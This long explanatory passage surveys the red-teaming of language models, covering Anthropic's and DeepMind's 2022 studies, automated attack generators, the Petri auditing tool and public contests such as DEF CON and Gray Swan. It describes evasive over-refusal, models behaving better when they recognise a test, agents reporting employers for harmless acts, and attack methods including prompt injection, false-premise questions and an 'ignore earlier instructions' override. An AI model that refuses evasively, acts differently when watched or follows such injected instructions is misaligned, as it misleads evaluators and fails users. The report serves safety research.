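A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The tester and the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.32. Reducing the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower) raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the tester who had carried out the attack raised it to 0.55.

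If a third of attacks succeed, two people who each labeled a third of attacks successful at random would agree 56% of the time, so a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to agreement of about 77%. Two reviewers with that kappa would disagree on nearly one attack in four, so an attack success rate depends a good deal on who does the judging.

Some attacks, such as requests for instructions on making a drug or weapon, also needed expert judges. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations for these.

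### Harmless because evasive

The best-of-16 models were hard to attack, but they often seemed to the researchers to stay harmless by dodging the question. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a more extreme case in a companion paper from April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some early feedback-trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues expected such a model to be "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful".

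A model can get an excellent harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying that it can't answer, which is much easier to learn than giving useful answers. The way Anthropic collected its data added to the problem. Testers always continued from the more harmful answer, so for the later parts of conversations, the preference model's training data contained bad answers and worse ones, but hardly any good ways of dealing with a hostile user. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data had few examples of this. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

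Evasive answers score so well on harmlessness that a harmlessness score means little without a helpfulness score next to it, and a helpfulness score also means little alone. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly to judge one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Models trained on both kinds of data could judge both, and larger ones did so better. MT-Bench might also not reveal that a model is evasive, because few of its questions come near a sensitive subject. Researchers later built separate tests for over-refusal.

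### From attacks to training data

Each time a tester chose the more harmful of two answers, the other answer became the preferred one in the training data. The preference model learned to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people would prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the preference model scores one response a point higher than another, the higher-scoring response should win 73% of the time. The chess rating formula uses the same curve, with one point here equal to about 174 rating points. During feedback training, the chat model answers many prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The core dataset for this work had about 42,000 comparisons from red-teaming and 44,000 from ordinary requests for help.

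The preference model also learns the crowdworkers' mistakes and tastes. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the attacks to train a model without human judgments of harm. They took 42,496 prompts that people had written during red-teaming and had a model write another 140,335. A chat model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. For the next stage of training, a model also took over the testers' job of comparing pairs of answers, but picked the less harmful answer instead of the more harmful one.

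Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than those trained on human judgments of harm, and the researchers found that they were almost never evasive. However, models given too much of this training added stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies to attacks.

Publishing the attacks was risky because anyone could use them to train a deliberately harmful model. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and people at three other companies before deciding that the benefit to researchers outweighed the risk. They regretted having no neutral forum to discuss the decision.

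### Comparing one exercise with the next

The 2022 study's comparisons between models are fairly solid because the same pool of people attacked randomly assigned models under the same instructions. Comparing results across studies is much less reliable, even when the same company runs both. For *Constitutional AI*, for example, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, hired them through Surge AI instead of Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and started from improved language models.

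The gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the April paper. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attributed this mainly to the new instruction, under which the second model no longer got credit for evasive answers. Because the scoring changed between the two papers, the smaller gap is not evidence that safety training had stopped working.

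A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem. The same paper reports running 64 stored prompts on successive versions of its models, sampling 256 answers to each prompt and scoring them automatically. This test shows only whether a new version handles those 64 attacks better than the old one. A new round of human testing can find new attacks, but a lower success rate than last year's could mean either that the model improved or that the testers were less skilled. To tell which, evaluators can include last year's model in the new round and assign testers to models at random, as Anthropic did with its twelve models.

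Findings also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that developers keep changing their products after release, so problems that testers found before launch may be gone and new ones may have appeared.

### What manual testing costs

The crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. The researchers estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to more than $15 per attack. Ahmad and colleagues say that smaller organisations may be unable to afford OpenAI's kind of expert testing on a large scale. They also say that seeing new models early can give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

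Attacking a model may also harm testers psychologically. Anthropic interviewed professionals who had worked to protect staff exposed to harmful content at large technology companies, and adopted much of their advice. It gave testers specific warnings, let them choose their own topics and avoid any they found upsetting, and recommended breaks, walks and time limits. Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, also got hourly pay without quotas, a preview that let them skip a conversation, and a group chat with the researchers.

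In a survey, reviewers rated their feelings after the work from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 1.73 for "attentive". Some wrote that the tasks were fun. But the survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from only 15 people, all reviewers with close support from the research team. The results can't show how people fare after months of attacking models full-time.

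Other red-teamers have had worse experiences. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. It cites one interview study in which people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Unlike content moderators, who look at material made by someone else, red-teamers have to think like attackers and help create the material. Confidentiality agreements can make it risky for them to talk about the work afterwards.

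Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teams borrow the routines actors use to step out of a disturbing role. A team could use separate accounts for attacks and regularly discuss as a group how the work felt. They also recommend varying people's assignments, as some social work organisations do. These proposals are based on analogies with other professions.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the effects directly. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which carry a stigma in the country, and asked them to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to express prejudice against graduates of those universities. Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply. Their self-esteem held steady, but they came to believe that others saw their group less favorably. Five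 reacted so badly that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

All this happened even though the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session, and let people stop at any time on full pay. The study had no comparison group, so some of the strain may have come simply from 45 minutes of demanding work. Still, 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time, and many valued helping to protect their own community. The fact that Anthropic's reviewers enjoyed the task is therefore poor evidence that it does no harm.

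### Manual red-teaming since 2022

Developers now rely more on specialists for dangerous or technical subjects. Scientists tested OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, on developing protocols for biological experiments and on laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Public contests have also opened red-teaming to volunteers.

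*PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red-teaming inside companies has spread beyond AI researchers to policy analysts, subject experts and product managers. They often don't know the vocabulary of attacks, and the work competes for time with the other tasks a product release requires. The paper also suggests that testers might keep more emotional distance from upsetting material if they write as an invented character described in the third person.

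Conversations can also run longer than the four exchanges Anthropic asked for in 2022. Attacks in the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues averaged 6.7 exchanges, and one took 26. A long conversation gives the tester more chances to adapt, but it is harder to reuse as a test, because a different model would answer the first message differently and the tester's later messages would no longer fit.

Recording is even harder with agents. OpenAI's list of areas to test includes models that browse, run code or make purchases. Such a model may buy something the user didn't ask for and still give a polite written answer, so the tester has to record every action it took as well as the conversation.

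## DeepMind's 2022 study: a language model that writes the tests

While Anthropic was paying people to attack its chat models, researchers at DeepMind used a language model instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot and another picked out the offensive answers. They did this partly because human testers overlook things. The paper gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but in 2016 users provoked Tay into sending racist tweets with a kind that Microsoft had missed.

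### Generate, answer, classify

The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Like Anthropic's prompted models, it had no extra training for chat and simply read a sample conversation with a polite, respectful assistant before the user's message. The test had three steps:

1. A generator, which was also Gopher, wrote a question.
2. The chatbot answered it.
3. A classifier estimated the probability that the answer was offensive, and anything from 50% up counted as a failure.

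The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had fine-tuned on conversations in which people attacked other chatbots. At the end, people looked for patterns in the failures.

The researchers wanted the questions to be ordinary English, whereas some automated methods search for any string of characters that breaks a model and often produce gibberish that no user would type. Many later systems, which Purpura and colleagues survey, make the testing adaptive by also sending the classifier's verdict back to the attacking model, which revises its attack and tries again.

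### Four ways of writing questions

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions. In the first, the generator continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no hint that they should cause trouble. This method produced the half million questions, 18,444 of which drew offensive replies.

The second method put five of those questions into the generator's prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with an r of 0.1.

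For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on questions that had already drawn offensive replies. The fourth method used reinforcement learning, the technique behind Anthropic's feedback-trained models, to reward the generator for drawing such replies. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive, so it rose steeply as r approached 1. The researchers also penalized the generator for drifting too far from its starting version, which was meant to keep the questions varied. They tried three strengths of this penalty.

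They then compared samples of equal size with 2,598 opening questions that people had written to provoke other chatbots. A higher number in the last column of the table means more varied questions.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 3.7 | 2.3 | 70.5 |
| From examples | 7.7 | 7.1 | 66.8 |
| Supervised training | 8.7 | 9.0 | 61.6 |
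| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9 | 13.5 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7 | 19.5 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3 | 18.9 | 23.3 |
| People | 11.7 | 35.6 | 69.1 |

With the weak penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

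With the strong penalty, the generator did slightly better than the human attackers, and its questions were nearly as varied. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because they had been attacking different chatbots and could not adapt to this one. They also used offensive questions much more often, so the two approaches probably expose different failures.

When the researchers made a smaller, 7-billion-parameter generator favour successful examples very strongly, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4% with no loss of variety. But the share of its questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 4.8% to 36.1%. Developers learn less about how the chatbot treats ordinary users when it is rude in reply to a rude question.

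### Reading 18,444 failures

To avoid reading 18,444 bad answers one by one, the researchers used software to sort the questions behind them into 100 clusters by wording. In one cluster, the questions invited the chatbot to imagine acting without rules or consequences, and it did. In others, it gave vulgar replies to questions about embarrassing moments or favourite things. Perez and colleagues suggest adding examples of the assistant rejecting a question's premise to the chatbot's sample conversation.

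DeepMind's researchers also listed the 100 phrases most likely to appear in offensive replies. One phrase led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text, and a developer could delete it from there. Thirty-seven of the phrases never occurred in the human attackers' conversations. This suggests that the generator found failures that people had missed, though its half a million questions also gave it far more chances.

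### Leaks, strangers' phone numbers and bias

The researchers next searched the same half million answers for text copied from the training data, counting any run of 13 words that also appeared in a training document. They found 1,709 such answers. In 821 of them, the copied words occurred only once in the training text, so a passage doesn't need to be common to leak. One answer presented a blogger's favourite books as the chatbot's own. Outsiders would struggle to run this check because they don't have the training text.

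The generator wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, then did the same for other kinds of personal information. Simple pattern-matching software searched the replies for such information.

| Type of detail | Replies containing one | Different ones | Of these, found in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

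Most of the details were absent from the training text, and many were clearly made up. Of the 32 Social Security numbers that appeared there, 31 looked fake and one may have been real. The phone numbers were more worrying. About 200 belonged to helplines, including suicide and poison-control lines, and the chatbot sometimes gave them in the wrong context. It also gave out a hospital's number as its own, and some real people's mobile numbers. Such mistakes send unwanted calls to strangers or busy emergency services. The search for home addresses found only one, which was apparently invented.

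Bias is harder to catch, because a single answer may look harmless while the overall pattern is unfair. The researchers therefore had the generator write names of groups and question templates with a blank for the group, then compared how often each group drew offensive replies. The chatbot spoke well of Jains and Sufi Muslims, and often badly of white men and other majority groups. Perez and colleagues suspect that the sample conversation, which emphasized respect and inclusion, had biased it in favour of minorities. Some of the generated groups, such as "people who like brunch" and gnomes, were not useful, so the researchers recommend treating the results as candidates for human review.

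Finally, the generator held conversations of up to eight messages with the chatbot. When it was instructed to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies the chatbot gave in a row, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive. The researchers conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that developers should end such conversations early. That advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove that earlier offensive replies cause later ones. Conversations that begin with several offensive replies may simply be the ones in which the generator was most provocative.

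### Why a reward for success narrows the search

Suppose one question draws an offensive reply 60% of the time, and a thousand quite different questions each do so 30% of the time. A generator rewarded only for success does best by repeating the first question, even though this exposes only one weakness. Asking all the others instead would expose a thousand weaknesses at half the success rate.

A developer who uses such results to fix the chatbot may correct only one recurring failure. The success rate would then fall sharply, and the chatbot would look much safer than it is.

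The search can also narrow to repetitive prompts that don't work. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to draw toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small OpenAI model. When they rewarded the generator for variety as well as success, 31% of the model's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% without an attack. When they removed the variety reward, the generator wrote prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of them drew toxic text.

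OpenAI's researchers tried to get both qualities at once. The method of Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, splits the job in two. A language model first draws up a long, varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. A generator then makes several attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt on its reward is:

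reward = success × novelty × brevity

Novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the terms multiply, a successful attack that repeats an old one scores very low. The similarity measure excludes the topic as far as possible, so the generator has to change its tactics to count as novel. The brevity term discourages the generator from padding its attacks with arbitrary text to make them look different.

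Beutel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, using goals from the conversations Anthropic published. Prompting a model to write attacks gave a variety score of 0.24 and a success rate of 1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success raised the success rate to 96%, but variety fell to 0.02. The full method succeeded 79% of the time, with a variety score of 0.14.

The 79% counts any answer that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged as unsafe. Answers met the particular goal only about 3% of the time, because the generator had largely drifted towards whatever set off the filter. The variety scores can also mislead. An earlier method that also rewarded novelty scored better than plain reinforcement learning, yet its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". A separate test used instructions hidden in documents and measured success only by a question specific to each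 goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time on that test, and prompting alone succeeded 2% of the time.

Researchers are still working on the problem in late 2026. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model three times, rewarding only success. Each time, the model ended with 61% to 63% of its original variety, while its success rate rose by at least 58 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so a short trial could have missed the decline.

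Rewarding variety helps, but it has drawbacks. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports finding 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best rival method, but it sorts attacks using a fixed list of strategies and can't add new ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a variety reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the reward made training fail completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

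### Written policies and automated auditors

Many automated methods start from a fixed list of harmful requests, which developers can train their models on. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from written policies instead. Each policy describes a category of unsafe content, and the generator looks for any request that gets the target model to violate it. When the rules change, the developer edits the policy instead of collecting new examples.

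Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measure coverage, diversity and fidelity as well as the success rate. Coverage is the share of categories and languages in which the generator finds many distinct failures, diversity is the number of different topics among those failures, and fidelity is how closely the requests resemble real users' messages. Improving one often worsens another, so they suggest putting coverage first when looking for unknown risks, diversity when collecting material for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a live product will break its rules.

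Automated testing has also moved from single questions to long simulated situations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this kind of testing. A person describes in ordinary language a situation to investigate. An auditor model then runs the scenario with the target model, writing the user's messages and simulating the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and picks out the worst cases for people to read.

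The first trial ran 111 of these descriptions, called seeds, on 14 models. The transcripts showed that some models, working as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The scores alone would not have explained this. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

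Petri has features of both red-teaming and benchmarks. The auditor adapts to the target's answers, but every model is tested on the same seeds and gets scores that anyone can compare. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and warned that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour.

The update also addressed many models' tendency to recognise a test and behave better during it, which DeepMind did not have to consider in 2022. Rewritten seeds and a filter for unrealistic messages together roughly halved how often Claude models showed this awareness. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the more realistic scenarios had hidden the opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models never noticed them.

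Making tests realistic remains difficult. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how well Petri's coding tests passed for real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. An add-on called Dish, from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, goes further by testing a model inside the software that normally runs it.

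In Petri's first trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Because Anthropic had also built the test, it had an obvious credibility problem. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

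### What automation leaves to people

Software can find more failures than human experts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, while human experts with the same query budget found 12. But the search covered six categories of failure that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Purpura and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human panels were far better than the automated methods of the time at attacks that unfold over several messages.

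Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Casper and colleagues object that DeepMind's approach needs a working classifier before the search begins. They argue that a developer who already has one could use it to filter the training text or the chatbot's answers, so red-teaming adds little. This argument goes too far, since DeepMind's clusters pointed to causes and fixes that a filter would not reveal. The objection is stronger for failures that nobody has defined yet.

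Their own experiment shows how much work the definition takes. They wanted to make GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produce false statements, so they first had people label 20,000 of its statements as true or false according to common knowledge. When they looked through the statements, they realised they needed a third label, "neither", for opinions and vague or obscure claims. Even then, the two people labelling each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

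For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on an existing collection of true and false claims. The generator learned to produce toxic nonsense, which this classifier reliably marked as false. With the purpose-built classifier, the generator steered GPT-3 towards American politics, a common subject of real misinformation.

People also have to notice when the classifier is wrong. DeepMind's classifier at first flagged 3.5 times too many of the generator's questions as offensive. A human attacker had always spoken first in its training conversations, so it had learned to associate opening messages with offence. The researchers identified the cause and removed the error by putting "Hello" before each question.

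Even a perfect classifier finds only the kind of harm it was built to detect. Perez and colleagues point out that one trained on hate speech will not detect misinformation. Their offensiveness classifier likewise could not detect the copied training text in their half million answers, which they found only because they also checked for copying.

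## DEF CON and later public contests

Public contests open red-teaming to people developers would not think to hire. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked chat models from eight companies at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs events there, organised the contest with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI.

The idea for the contest came from the 2022 convention, where AI Village let visitors try image generators. One visitor typed "good nurses" and accidentally got sexual imagery. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the group's founder, Sven Cattell, recalls that companies lost interest in a contest after ChatGPT's release, when users were already posting its failures online. The organisers gave up in January 2023, but White House support and a trial with 30 community college students revived the plan. Under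 the final agreement, the organisers would hide which model was which and wait six months before disclosing what people found.

### Fifty minutes with an unnamed model

The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. Microsoft also took part, but without a model of its own. Each contestant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model.

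Contestants chose from 21 challenges, which included getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a calculation wrong, invent a landmark, claim to be human, and treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match each challenge to principles, such as privacy, in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

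When contestants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading, and each success earned points. Graders didn't always agree. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a contestant who had to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another and got it to rate doctors above other professions. Some graders thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, thought it had ranked people, since chance alone doesn't decide who becomes a doctor. After a rehearsal at Howard University, Cattell had already concluded that more than one person needed to decide final grades, because he lacked the cultural background to judge some submissions.

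### What the contestants got the models to do

Over two and a half days, contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. Graders accepted 2,702 (42%) of those submissions. The table combines conversation counts from the organisers' slides with success rates from the event's 2024 report, as given by ITPro Today.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
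| Wrong maths | 1,668 | 76 |
| Made-up places | 1,069 | 61 |
| False claims about US law | 435 | 45 |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40 |
| Calling some people less valuable | 773 | 24 |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20 |

These rates make the models look easier to break than they were, because people submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. Accepted submissions made up 15% of all conversations. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) shows how much a success rate depends on the unit counted. In the same set of attacks on Crucible, a website that hosts hacking challenges for language models, only 2% of queries succeeded, but users solved 49% of the challenges they attempted.

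Well-known tricks mostly failed at DEF CON. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions never worked in 580 tries. Asking a question with a false claim built into it was more effective. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the model discussed the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

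The event's report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints in part, concludes that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People naturally tell a chatbot their opinions and circumstances, and can unintentionally push it towards the answer they want. This is probably the contest's most useful result, because it concerns users who aren't trying to attack the model.

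The success rates are weak evidence about any particular model. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra filters, and the data don't show which company's model gave each answer. AI Village later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 contest had not led to the discovery of unknown flaws.

### The 2024 contest: one bad answer is not enough

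At DEF CON in August 2024, contestants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and wrote 200 reports, for which the organisers paid $7,400 in bounties.

Contestants had to find a flaw in OLMo, meaning behaviour outside the purpose its developer had stated in the model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance. Judges asked whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could report only the failures.

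Many contestants began by submitting single jailbreaks, and the judges sent most reports back. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that even if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, an attacker needs only about 100 tries on average to get a bad answer. The judges raised the full bounty, paid for evidence that the model card needed changing, tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single working prompt. They received so many jailbreaks that they stopped accepting them for the $50 bounty at the end of the first day.

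One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. But he kept talking to the judges, learned to demonstrate broader failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have persisted without the early $50 payments.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for best single submission and described the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Shea-Blymyer earned a first bounty with a jailbreak, then realised after talking to an organiser that the model card was the thing to attack.

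OLMo's model card didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research, with bad results, and asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist. One was a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", supposedly relevant to a case about food trucks. OLMo supplied a bill number and described the bill's contents. The judges wanted 20 such prompts, so Shea-Blymyer added 12 to the original eight. The prompts showed that OLMo would give legal advice, get it wrong and invent documents to support it. The Allen Institute added a warning to the card.

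The repair changed the documentation but not the model. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which contestants hadn't received. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes such mistakes much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since someone who never opens the model card will still get the same invented law.

The reports also led the judges to a fault in how the organisers had connected the two programs. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it passed the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than they would have been with the guaranteed refusal the judges had expected. The judges could look up this setting, which was hidden from contestants.

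### From an example to a failure rate

The 2024 rules brought red-teaming closer to measurement because they took into account how often a failure happened. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a card stating that a model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One toxic answer doesn't contradict this, since the card allows for one in 20.

Suppose a tester asks ten such questions and the model answers one of them. That is a failure rate of 10%, twice what the card allows. But a model that refuses exactly 95% of the time would answer at least one question in ten with probability

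1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

so the result could easily be bad luck. If the tester asks 100 questions and the model answers ten, the failure rate is again 10%, but a model that keeps its promise would do this badly only about 3% of the time.

Asking more questions doesn't help if the tester reports only the worst topic. Someone who tries 100 narrow topics, with 100 questions on each, should expect about three topics to look this bad by chance. A fresh set of questions on the suspicious topic would show whether the problem was real, but no calculation can settle whether it matters. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a refusal rate of 90% for toxic questions about left-handed people should change the card.

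A good flaw report is in effect a small benchmark, with a set of prompts, a way of judging the answers and a failure rate. The developer can rerun it on the next version of the model. Unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the tester first searches freely for a weak area and then measures it. The failure rate applies to that area and is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will meet the problem.

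The organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's model card were accurate, but found that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. For the 2025 event, AI Village therefore planned to pay bounties to people who showed that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong.

### Prize contests in 2025 and 2026

Companies also began using public contests to test particular defences. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question the filters were supposed to block. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single input that would consistently get past the defences. Such a contest can give good evidence about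 one filter, but it isn't designed to find a problem like OLMo's legal advice.

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, has run contests on its own website, also called Arena, since September 2024. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), contestants in the first contest broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day.

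In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a contest in attacking AI agents. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or roughly once in 29 tries. Gray Swan reports that every model failed many times on every type of behaviour tested.

Gray Swan relaunched its site in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, for $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Contestants tested agents against prompt injection by hiding instructions in material such as web pages or forum posts. The company released new scenarios each week until 2 November and ran them in simulated environments so that a hijacked agent couldn't do real damage.

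Attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn the number of people able and willing to test the leading models has since shrunk. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more testers. Fredrikson also said the leading developers have made their models much more robust, though several of those developers are Gray Swan's clients.

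### What a contest leaderboard ranks

The 2023 DEF CON leaderboard ranked testers. The winner, under the username cody3, had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, scored 510 points and received a graphics card worth $4,500. Assigning models at random would also have been a good basis for ranking them, but CyberScoop expected the contest report to leave out comparisons between companies. Cattell told the site that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

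Gray Swan's 2025 contest ranked both the testers and the models, comparing the models by attack success rate. Model rankings need more careful interpretation than tester rankings. When contestants can choose their targets, beginners may spend their time on weak models while experts work on strong ones, in which case the rates reflect who attacked each model as well as how robust it was. Prize rules can also change where people spend their effort, as the $50 bounties did in 2024.

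### "Security theater" and what prompting misses

Feffer and colleagues, who included the 2023 contest among their six cases, base their "security theater" criticism partly on how little the US government's definition of red-teaming requires. A company can meet the definition without establishing which risks the exercise can catch or whether red-teaming is enough on its own. When the company then announces that it has red-teamed a product, it reassures regulators and the public without giving them much evidence that the product is safe.

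The paper lists questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model people will test, what level of risk is acceptable and who must carry out repairs. The 2023 contest does poorly on these questions, since the public couldn't tell which model had failed or what its maker did next. The 2024 contest does much better because it had a named target, a written standard of evidence and a public record of changes to the model card.

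The 2023 figures also fit the paper's finding that crowds with little time favour harms that are easy to elicit. The credit card, maths and administrator-access challenges accounted for 31% of conversations, and the overcorrection challenge for 1%.

A different criticism comes from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helped host the 2023 contest. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They argue that testers who only type prompts see how a model behaves but learn little about the organisation that built it or the society that uses it. Research on disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger examined normal working routines as well as faulty equipment, and red teams in the armed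 forces and computer security often examine such routines too.

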